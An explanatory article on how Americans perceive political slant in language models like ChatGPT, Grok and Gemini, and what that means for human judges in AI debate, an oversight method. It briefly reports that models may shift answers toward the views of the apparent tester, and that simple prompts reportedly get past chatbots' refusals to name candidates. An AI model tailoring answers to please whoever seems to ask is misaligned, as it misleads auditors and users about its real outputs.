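# Perceived political slant of language models and its effect on user trust and AI debate

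## What is perceived political slant, and why would it matter in a debate between AIs?

Perceived political slant is the political lean that people see in a language model or its answers, whether or not a test of the model would find one. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. The public uses the best-known models as chatbots: ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, and Grok from xAI. The company that builds and releases a model is its developer.

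In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay in his newsletter Free Systems, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall estimates from a survey he ran with colleagues that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. Readers who think the chatbot is on the other side may take its answer differently from those who think it is on their side or neutral.

Perceived slant also matters in AI debate, where two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right. Some researchers want to use debate to help keep advanced AI under human control. If the person thinks she can tell the systems' political leanings, she may judge them by how those leanings compare with her own.

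### Perceived slant and measured slant

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer measure perceived slant by asking each model about contentious political topics, as Free Systems describes. They show the answers to a representative sample of Americans, who report whether an answer leans and in which direction, then average these reports into a score for the model. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics, in which Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models lean left.

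Measured slant is the lean a tester finds by checking a model's answers against a fixed standard, such as a quiz, a coding scheme or the positions of political parties. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested chatbots with two quizzes. The Political Compass Test uses 62 questions to place the taker on an economic and a social scale, and a Pew Research Center quiz compares the taker with the wider population.

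A model's score on a political quiz depends a good deal on how the tester asks the questions, even though it looks more objective than a survey of impressions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* reran a Washington Post test that had found ChatGPT giving mostly left-only answers. Removing the Post's 30-word limit lowered the left-only share to 62%, and also removing the rest of its standing instructions lowered it to 34%. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) adds that a model may shift its answers towards the views of the sort of person who seems to be asking, in which case the score partly reflects the tester.

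Perceived slant can differ from measured slant in either direction. Hall told Stanford's business school magazine that users may find a factually wrong answer neutral and a correct one partisan (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). A person judging a debate usually won't have an audit of the models. She has only the text of the debate and whatever she has heard about the companies, so perceived slant is the kind that could affect her verdict.

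### Text cues and label cues

Those are two different routes, and most of the questions about slant in debate turn on which of them is at work.

A *text cue* is a sign of political lean that a reader finds in the words of an answer. Harrison describes an example from the survey, in which researchers asked each model whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable" and did not mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence. Respondents read the answer as left-leaning, and both the wording and the omissions could have given them that impression.

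A *label cue* is a sign of slant that the reader takes from the name of the model or developer, or from what other people say about them. Someone who has never read Grok's output may still have a view of its politics, because Elon Musk runs xAI and has long complained about "woke" AI. Label cues can conflict with text cues. Free Systems reports ratings from late summer 2025 in which Grok's answers were the most left-leaning of the major models, although Musk's reputation would lead readers to expect otherwise. The Polarization Research Lab's respondents saw anonymised answers, so the survey captured only text cues.

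A label can change how a text is rated even when the text stays the same. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), AI models rated one another's writing under true names, false names and no names. Claude's texts scored 60% under their own label and about 18% when labeled "Gemini". The raters were AI models judging general preference, so this is evidence about brand names, not about politics or people.

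### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, were trying to solve a problem of supervision. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and the ratings are worthless when the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Their proposal, *AI debate*, gives that person a second AI system whose interest lies in exposing the first:

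1. Two AI systems, the *debaters*, receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A *judge* reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and training pushes each debater to win.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each debater had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other's case. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat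 this as a claim to test and do not assume that it holds in every setting.

In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Later experimenters have mostly assigned them opposing answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did this and also let the judge speak to the debaters between turns. The judge may be a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters.

Researchers test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it before accepting or rejecting that answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran three-round debates and consultancies with human judges on claims about COVID-19. The consultant argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge could not do well simply by agreeing with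 it. Judges reached the correct verdict in 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies.

A newer experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It used little-known scientific and technological topics, and by design about half the judges started with the wrong general belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it about the same.

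### Questions with no answer key

The experimenters could calculate percentages like these only because they already knew the correct answers. Experts had checked the COVID-19 claims against journal articles, and Carro and colleagues wrote each pair of statements so that one was true and one false.

Political questions often have no such answer key. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives an example of a question that might be debated: which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. Hall observes in Harrison's article that people may agree on the basic facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most. If one judge votes for abolition, another who is equally well informed could reasonably disagree, and there is no answer key to mark either of them wrong.

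In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they counted how often each debater won. A win rate shows which debater persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge should have been persuaded.

"AI Safety via Debate", the paper that proposed the method, notes that a reader could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in a photograph and remain sceptical about complex moral questions. It asks whether people could be argued out of "initially wrong moral sentiments", and its list of future work calls for experiments on value judgements with biased judges.

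The lack of an answer key also makes prejudice harder to detect. On a factual question, a prejudiced judge gets more answers wrong, and the experimenter can count the errors. On a value question, the experimenter has to test for prejudice indirectly, by keeping the arguments the same, changing something that should make no difference, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### What it means to discount a debater

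A judge *discounts* a debater when she gives its message less weight because of who sent it. For example, if she finds an anonymous argument strong, but finds it weak after learning that it was produced by a company she associates with the other political party, the discount is the drop in her assessment.

Psychologists have long known that people show this pattern. In an experiment by Hanel and colleagues (2018), described in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless aphorisms credited to a politician from their own party (their *in-party*) and less with the same aphorisms credited to the rival party (their *out-party*).

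AI raters can behave similarly, although the gap is less regular. Loi gave several models fixed arguments about American AI policy under different letterheads. One model, GPT-6 Sol, gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.36 under the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war campaign group, and 0.64 under that of the College Republicans. It scored a civil-rights argument nearly the same under both names, at 0.74 and 0.72, so the effect of the name depended on the argument. Loi also points out that he had no unsigned version for comparison, so it is unclear whether the CODEPINK name lowered the score or the College Republicans name raised it. Establishing a discount requires a *blind evaluation*, in which the judge rates the argument without learning which model or developer produced it.

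Disliking a conclusion is different from discounting the speaker. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A judge with that bias would mark down an argument for a conclusion they reject, whoever made it.

People may also discount a source they see as biased for more than one reason. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that warning Americans of ChatGPT's bias against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, and it distinguishes two explanations. Listeners may judge the message by its source and stop attending to the argument. Or the mention of the other party may stir their own loyalty, so that they attend closely and look for objections. This is *motivated reasoning*, weighing evidence so as to protect a belief or loyalty one already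 has. The difference would matter in a debate because a judge who has stopped listening will miss a good rebuttal, while a judge looking for objections may seize on a bad one.

### Two debaters on rent control

Rent control, a law that limits what landlords may charge, is a convenient test case because it raises questions of both fact and value. One factual question is whether it is beneficial, and DiGiuseppe and Robison count belief in its benefits among six popular misconceptions, meaning views at odds with the consensus of orthodox academic economists. The value question is how much the security of people who already have a flat should count against the chances of people still looking for one, or against an owner's freedom to set the price. Rent control is also a partisan issue, and DiGiuseppe and Robison treat a Republican who supports it as out of step with her party.

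Suppose a city is deciding whether to adopt rent control. Debater A argues for it and Debater B argues against it, and each gets three turns. A Republican judge and a Democratic judge read the same transcript.

In the first version, the debaters are named only A and B, so any politics the judges detect must come from the text. If A writes that housing is a human right, the Republican judge may associate A with the other party and give A's figures on evictions less weight than she would have given them from a neutral source. B's language about property rights could lead the Democratic judge to discount B's evidence in the same way. The verdict alone would not reveal this effect, because a Republican vote for B might instead reflect B's better arguments or the judge's existing opposition to rent control. An experimenter could isolate the effect of wording by rewriting A's case with the same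 claims in different vocabulary, such as saying that families should not lose the street they grew up on, and giving that version to other Republican judges.

If the experimenter assigned the sides by a coin toss, the side a debater argues is a poor guide to its politics. A judge who knows about the coin toss has little reason to conclude that A is a left-wing model, but she may do so anyway.

In the second version, the transcript is identical except that A's turns are headed "Grok, by xAI" and B's are headed "ChatGPT, by OpenAI". New judges from each party read it. Because the arguments have not changed, any difference between their verdicts and the first group's, beyond what chance would produce, has to come from the labels. A Republican who thinks of Grok as Musk's model may listen more patiently to its case for rent control, while a Democrat who thinks of it the same way may turn against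 a case she would otherwise have welcomed. Swapping the headings for half the judges shows whether they discount the same model's arguments whichever side it takes.

Many experiments use the same model for both sides. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o debate GPT-4o, and Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. If both debaters are labelled "ChatGPT, by OpenAI", a judge who distrusts OpenAI distrusts both and still has to choose one, so much of the effect of her distrust might cancel out. It would not cancel out in a consultancy, because she could reject the only adviser she has. Even in a debate it may not cancel out completely, since the same two source labels had uneven effects in Loi's test. A judge who thinks of OpenAI as left-leaning might find ChatGPT's case against rent control more convincing than its case for it, because she did not expect that argument from that source.

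## Do Republicans and Democrats both see language models as left-leaning?

Republicans and Democrats both saw language models as left-leaning in a survey released in May 2025 by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. The survey provides the largest part of the evidence on this question. It has circulated as a Stanford technical report, *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluations*, and may not have been peer-reviewed by a journal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) still cited the technical report in June 2026, and Hall's faculty page at Stanford Graduate School of Business does not list the study among his journal articles.

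### How the survey worked

Earlier testers often gave models political quizzes. Hall told Harrison that quizzes do not resemble the way people use these tools, so he and his colleagues wrote questions that someone might plausibly type into a chatbot. They put 30 of these to 24 models from eight companies.

*These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) gives the wording of two of the questions. One is whether the United States should enact additional tariffs on foreign goods or not. The other is "Should the federal minimum wage be significantly increased or remain at its current level?" Both include the two options, which keeps the wording from pushing the model towards either. Other topics included gun control, school vouchers, defunding the police, birthright citizenship, and whether Russia is an ally. The researchers also asked respondents what else they would ask a model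 and added some of their suggestions to the list.

The 10,007 respondents lived in the United States and, according to Shibu, already used AI. Each compared pairs of anonymous answers. Grimmer told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that respondents said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. They made 180,126 judgments, which works out to 18 per person.

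Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one alone, but their judgment of an answer may depend on the one it is paired with. For example, an answer that recommends a modest rise in the minimum wage might look neutral next to one that calls low pay exploitation, and left-leaning next to one that only lists pros and cons. Varying the pairs averages out much of this effect. But if nearly all the models lean left, a mildly left-leaning answer will usually be paired with another left-leaning answer, and may look milder than it would alone. If anything, this would make the survey understate the lean.

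The researchers also tested whether AI models could do the rating and found that they did it poorly. Grimmer told Fox Business that models "can't assess bias in the same way that our respondents could". On Free Systems, Hall makes the same criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had recently published studies of their own models' politics that relied on automated graders. He reports that AI models' grades often differ from Americans' perceptions of the same text. An experiment that used an AI judge to study debate would have the same problem, because the judge might react to a debater's politics differently than a person would.

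### From judgments to a slant score

Free Systems describes the last step as averaging the respondents' evaluations. A negative score means that the average leans towards the Democrats. Fox Business gives scores for two of the models, o3 from OpenAI and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, along with the number of topics on which respondents saw each kind of lean:

| Model | Average slant | Left-leaning topics | Topics with no slant | Right-leaning topics |
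|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

The simplest scoring that fits Hall's description counts a judgment of left-leaning as −1, right-leaning as +1 and unslanted as 0. For example, if 100 people judged an answer about the minimum wage, and 30 found it left-leaning, 13 right-leaning and 57 unslanted, its score would be (−30 + 13) / 100 = −0.17, the same as o3's average.

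Very different reactions can produce that number. If 17 people find the answer left-leaning and the other 83 see no slant, the score is again −0.17. It is also −0.17 if 55 people say left, 38 say right and 7 see no slant. In that case, nearly everyone sees a bias, but they disagree about its direction. Grimmer said the team's questions also allowed it to calculate the share of a model's answers that people found biased, which would separate these cases.

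If the scale does work this way, −0.17 is a fairly modest lean. In every 100 judgments, 17 more put the model on the left than on the right. I don't think this score shows that the typical respondent found o3's answers strongly partisan.

Some of Gemini's 21 topics with "no slant" may be ones where readers saw a lean too small for the sample to confirm. The 24 models and 30 topics make 720 combinations, so each would get about 250 judgments if they were spread evenly. If those judgments split as in the first example, chance alone could move a model's score on one topic by about 0.08 in either direction, which would make a true lean of −0.05 hard to tell from zero.

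### What each party saw

Harrison reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models from seven.

Democrats mostly saw the answers as leaning towards their own party, which they had no partisan reason to complain about. Their views matter most here because partisans might see bias in anything that fails to take their side. If that alone explained the results, Republicans would have called the answers left-leaning and Democrats would have called the same answers right-leaning.

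Party loyalty probably still had some influence, since Republicans saw a bigger slant in the same material. Without an independent measure of slant, the survey cannot show which party was closer to the truth. Republicans may have exaggerated the slant, or Democrats may have underestimated it because they share the views expressed.

Agreement between Republicans and Democrats also doesn't show that the models' reasoning favours the left, because both groups could have been reacting to the same vocabulary. American readers may associate a word like "fairness" with Democrats whatever argument it appears in. This matters less for a debate than for an audit, since a judge who reacts to vocabulary is still reacting to something in the transcript.

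Respondents saw the strongest left lean in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. OpenAI's average perceived slant was four times Google's, which was the smallest. The averages for Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were not statistically distinguishable from neutral.

The fourfold figure is less precise than it sounds, because Google's average was close to zero and dividing by a number close to zero gives an unstable ratio. For example, changing a hypothetical Google score from −0.04 to −0.02 would double the ratio. The safer conclusion is that OpenAI's models looked clearly more left-leaning than Google's.

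The same point explains why press accounts disagree about whether all the models leaned left. Fox Business reported that they did, and Grimmer said the most surprising finding was that every model had at least a slight leftward estimate. Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, claims a significant lean for "nearly all" of them. Both can be true, because an estimate can be slightly left of zero without being distinguishable from zero.

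The overall averages for Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral, which is hard to reconcile with the counts by party. Democrats saw a slant in seven of the eight companies, so they must have seen one in at least one of these two, and Republicans saw one in both. The counts may include very small leans, or Democrats may have seen one of the two companies as leaning right. Either way, "seven of eight" does not mean that Democrats saw seven companies as strongly left-wing.

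OpenAI told Fox Business in response to the findings that it built ChatGPT to help people learn and explore ideas, not to push particular viewpoints, and that users can customise it. The researchers replied that they had studied how users perceive the default answers, not the companies' motives. A company can sincerely aim for neutrality and still release a model that most readers see as left-leaning.

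### Grok and the later wave

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer repeated the survey with the major models available by late summer 2025. This time, readers saw Grok, rather than OpenAI's models, as the most left-leaning. Free Systems reports that readers rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning.

In the second wave, Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall shows results by party. The parties therefore agreed less than they had earlier, but the earlier results were averages for eight companies, so comparing them with results for five models can't show whether Democrats' views had changed.

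Respondents also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than members of the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that had scored as unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole do not want an AI that echoes their own politics.

I think it is plausible that people like an answer more when they see it as unbiased, but the causation could also run the other way, since someone who likes an answer may be more willing to call it unbiased. The experiment in which researchers asked models to be neutral is better evidence on that question because it changed the answers themselves, which then looked less slanted.

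On the death penalty question in this wave, respondents rated an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning and Gemini's as neutral. They would probably not have rated the answers this way if they had simply assumed that all AI writing was left-wing. Gemini's right-leaning ratings on three topics in the first wave are further evidence against that assumption.

The closest thing to a 2026 wave is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, by a different team (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It drew on the Westwood team's topics and had Americans rate newer models without knowing which was which. Default answers leaned liberal for GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama but not for Grok. The results for Gemini and Grok differ from Hall's, which may be due to newer model versions or to the different measure. Stray and colleagues call an answer liberal-leaning if people on the liberal side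 of an issue approve of it more than people on the conservative side do, whereas the earlier respondents said directly which party an answer favoured.

Grok's reputation is especially hard to summarize with one finding because tests of what it writes also disagree. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which Grok leaned left more often than not. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* covers a test in which a later version, Grok 4.7, mostly chose Republicans when told to name a candidate. Readers in late summer 2025 generally saw Grok as the most left-wing model, but someone judging a debate with Grok today will be reading a different model.

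### What hiding the names does and does not rule out

The Westwood team removed the models' names, so respondents could not rate an answer as left-leaning out of dislike for Sam Altman or right-leaning out of dislike for Elon Musk. Any lean they saw had to come from the answers or from their beliefs about AI in general.

This makes the survey a good but imperfect test of text cues. Respondents knew that AI had written the answers, since the researchers asked whether they would consider using the model that wrote them. Someone who had heard politicians complain about "woke AI" might have looked for a left-wing slant in every answer. This could make all the models seem more left-leaning, but it could not explain why OpenAI's models scored so much further left than Google's, because respondents did not see the models' names.

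Because the survey withheld the models' names, it also cannot show how knowing them would affect readers' judgments. American readers placed DeepSeek's answers near the centre without knowing that a Chinese company had made the model. Knowing this might have made them more suspicious of the same answers, or it might have made no difference. Testing this would require a second group of respondents who saw the same answers with the names attached.

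The survey also differs from a debate because it collected each model's default answers, given without being told which side to take, whereas debaters usually argue an assigned side. A model that favours abolishing the death penalty by default may have to argue for keeping it, and its text will then probably contain arguments that readers associate with Republicans. The survey's finding that ordinary readers detect politics in unlabelled AI writing, and broadly agree about its direction, still applies to debate. The score for a company's default answers is a much weaker guide to how its debater will come across.

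### Who and what the survey leaves out

Respondents judged whether answers leaned towards the Democrats or the Republicans, but what those labels mean depends on the parties' positions at the time. An answer opposing new tariffs would have sounded Republican in the 1990s, but in 2025 it contradicted a Republican president's policy. The labels might be of little use to readers in other countries. Even in the United States they are only a proxy for people's views on a given issue, which is why Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue. They also note that an answer can have no slant and still please nobody, as when a model refuses to answer.

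The researchers chose contentious questions about values, with no clear right answer, which makes it less likely that respondents mistook plain facts for bias. But this leaves open how respondents would react to factual answers. Hall told Harrison that he and his colleagues plan to test questions where the facts are clear, and he suspects that an answer in the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" may itself come across as biased. This gap matters for AI debate because most debate experiments use questions with a correct answer. A judge might accept a debater's politics on the death penalty as opinion but distrust its figures on vaccine safety, or the reverse.

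Respondents read single answers rather than conversations. A model that answers briefly has to leave things out, and the omissions can look like a political lean. *AI politically biased*, in Jewish World Review, describes a 2026 Washington Post test modelled on the Westwood team's research. The test's 30-word limit left the models little room to mention both sides. A real user can ask a follow-up question, and in a debate, an omission that looked partisan in the survey might do less damage because the judge would read the missing argument in the opponent's next turn.

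**The survey's answers were not personalised.** ChatGPT can use earlier conversations in its replies, so two people may get different answers to the same question. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test with 160 American users in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. Participants asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations. The results are preliminary, and two AI models did the scoring, a kind of grading that Hall found to diverge from human perception. If the shift is real, partisans using their own accounts will see answers slightly closer to their own side than the anonymous answers in the survey. Judges of a debate normally all read the same transcript, so personalisation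 affects the survey's implications for everyday use more than its implications for debate.

Newer models have replaced those tested in the first wave, such as o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. By October 2026, IBTimes UK was reporting on GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. Hall told Harrison that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly. He suggested that companies could survey small groups of users from time to time and train AI models to predict their reactions, though he said AI could not yet make those predictions accurately. For now, new models come out without a perceived-slant score, so people have to rely on the scores of earlier models or on tests of what the new models write.

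## Do the models' answers bear the perception out?

Test results mostly support the perception that language models lean left. The results agree less about individual models, partly because testers set different tasks and partly because the models change. Grok is the clearest exception. In October 2026 it mostly recommended Republicans in a test where OpenAI's model mostly recommended Democrats, about a year after American readers had rated its answers the most left-leaning of any major model.

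### One-sided answers in the Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same political questions to six models. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the newspaper used the models' APIs, which let software send requests without the chatbot app, with no personalisation and a limit of 30 words per answer. It then sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. Business Today gives the full results for four models. The Decoder gives only the left-only share for DeepSeek's model and for Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab.

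| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | – | – |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one right-only answer, which was 3% of its total, so the test must have had about 30 questions. With so few questions, small gaps mean little. Grok's 40% and 33% are about 12 and 10 answers, and a slightly different list of questions could have reversed their order. But GPT-5.5 gave about 24 left-only answers to Gemini's 2, a gap far too wide to be luck.

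The word limit and the Post's other instructions probably inflated the left-only shares, since ChatGPT's fell to 34% in a rerun without them. But every model had the same limit, and Gemini still gave both sides in nearly every answer. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

In the table, Grok and Gemini both come out 7 points to the left if you subtract the right-only share of answers from the left-only share. Gemini gives both sides almost every time. Grok gives only one side in nearly three out of four answers, but its left-only and right-only answers roughly cancel out. Someone who asks Grok a single question will probably get a one-sided answer, even though its average looks close to neutral.

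The table partly matches the blind reader ratings. Readers in the first survey saw the strongest lean in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's, and the same two companies were at the two ends in the Post's test. DeepSeek and Grok don't fit. Readers found DeepSeek's answers close to neutral in 2025, but the Post found 70% of them left-only in 2026. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model the Post tested. The models may have changed, since both companies released new versions in between, or readers may notice different things from someone counting arguments.

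### Quizzes and writing tasks

Brookings researchers who gave political quizzes to seven chatbots also found that the mainstream ones leaned left when they answered. They asked each question three times, in a new chat window each time, and entered the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options. Gemini refused throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, refused much more often than the previous version.

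Grok scored further to the right on the Political Compass Test than it had in an earlier researcher's results, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The two quizzes cover different topics, and a developer who adjusts a model's answers on some topics may not change its answers on others.

Arya's apparent slant varied with the task. In the Brookings study it gave conservative answers to almost every question, and it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. In the Post's test, half its answers were purely left-leaning. Choosing "strongly agree" from a list differs from writing an argument about a policy, and Gab may have trained the model for the first without much changing the second. Arya also did not give the same answer all three times on 42.5% of the quiz questions.

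Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested models on tasks closer to what people ask chatbots to do. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, they asked six models to write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy statements, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro". They collected about 148,000 responses. An AI classifier labelled each text as supporting the statement, opposing it or balanced, and the researchers turned these labels into a score from +2 (full support) to −2 (full opposition).

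OpenAI's model, which had given the most one-sided answers in the Post's test, was the most balanced in the Swedish one. On 77 of the 107 statements, most of its texts were neutral or ambivalent. Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, it scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83.

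Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's distance from each of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were nominally closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure also favours moderate parties. A model that always wrote balanced text would score 0 on every issue, one point from a party that partly agrees and two from a party that fully agrees, so it would come out closest to the party with the mildest views. For a model as balanced as OpenAI's, the distances may reflect how strongly the parties state their views as much as which side the model is on.

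They contrast this with an earlier American study that used a similar method and found all the models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state, so an answer that sounds left-wing to an American may sound ordinary to a Swede. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested several popular models on a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 general election and found them centrist or left of centre.

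### Naming a candidate

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran the test that separated Grok and OpenAI's model most sharply. In October 2026 it asked both models, through their APIs with web search on, whom to vote for in hundreds of American races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) analyzes the data Convovo published. In the main sample, each model answered three times for each of 479 races, giving 1,437 answers per model.

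GPT-6.1 Sol named a Democrat or a Republican in 1,111 answers, and it named a Democrat in 1,082 of them (97%). Grok 4.7 did so in 1,038 answers, and it named a Republican in 952 of them (92%). These percentages exclude refusals, 313 for GPT and 375 for Grok. As a share of all answers, GPT chose the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 66% of the time. The split is still wide, but less extreme than the headlines suggested.

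Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, states that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The models therefore weren't simply picking likely winners.

Much of Grok's preference may have come from what it found online. IBTimes UK reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and that Grok searched mostly for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion. Parikh then ran 30 races with search off. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh interprets this to mean that GPT's preference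 is in the model, while Grok's depends largely on its searches.

He may well be right, but two details weaken the inference. In a larger run of all 479 races, Convovo both removed search and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused every time in 441 races, but 林 points out that Convovo had changed two things at once. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If xAI put political instructions there, they could have affected what Grok searched for.

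*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read to answer voters' questions about the 2026 Senate races and found something quite different. Grok relied heavily on the New York Times. The same model may use different sources when asked about a race than when pressed for a name.

People rarely receive answers like Convovo's in ordinary use. ChatGPT and Grok refused the same question in their consumer apps, and OpenAI objected to the study for that reason, although Parikh told reporters that simple prompts could get around the refusals. In the CITP Blog test with users' own accounts, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about elections vary. The CITP researchers cite 8% of American adults from the Pew Research Center and 40% from another survey, and attribute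 the gap to the wording of the question.

### One verdict for all the models?

It is still fair to say that most language models lean left by default when they answer American policy questions. But this generalization is a poor guide to any particular model, as Grok's history shows.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, to tell it to assume that some information in the media is biased. Users complained that Grok had shifted to the right. The same month, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings also cites a New York Times comparison in which Grok's July version gave more right-leaning answers than its May version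 to over half the questions.

Yet later that summer, the readers in Hall's second survey rated Grok the most left-leaning major model. In November MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, complained that Grok was recommending Democrats for governor of Virginia and mayor of New York. The July changes may have affected only some topics, or xAI may have adjusted the model again. Either way, a developer can change the political slant of a model's answers overnight by editing its instructions, without announcing a new version.

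Results can also differ when the version stays the same. Vetto, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages about Brazil's 2026 election. An AI model played the user, and a panel of four AI models judged the conversations. Vetto used the same versions of Grok, Claude, GPT and Gemini as the Post, which had found Gemini by far the most balanced. In Vetto's test, Gemini passed least often, at 30%, and Grok most often, at 72%. Gemini may give both sides in a short answer but drift over a long conversation, or the AI judges may have applied a different standard of neutrality from the Post's.

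The task is different again in a debate, where models are assigned a side to argue. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked models to argue in writing that a proposal was a bad idea, the models complied at least 97% of the time. When asked to argue in favour, they complied 83% to 93% of the time on average, depending on the model. A model's default lean may still affect how well it argues, but it will seldom determine which side it takes.

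### Can readers see a slant that is not there?

Supporters of opposing sides can watch the same neutral news report and each conclude that it is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1985 by showing pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side. Republicans who see left-wing bias in ChatGPT could be making the same mistake.

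Westwood, Grimmer and Hall answer that Democrats saw the left-wing lean too, which is a strong argument against the simple version of the effect.

It is weaker against a milder version, the *relative* hostile media effect, in which both sides agree on the direction of a slant but the side it disfavours sees more of it. The survey showed this pattern. The agreed direction probably reflects something in the text, but the true size of the lean could lie between the two groups' ratings or outside them.

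The argument also applies only to models on which the parties agree. In the second survey, the parties disagreed about two of the five models, so any lean that Republicans saw in those two could come from their own loyalties.

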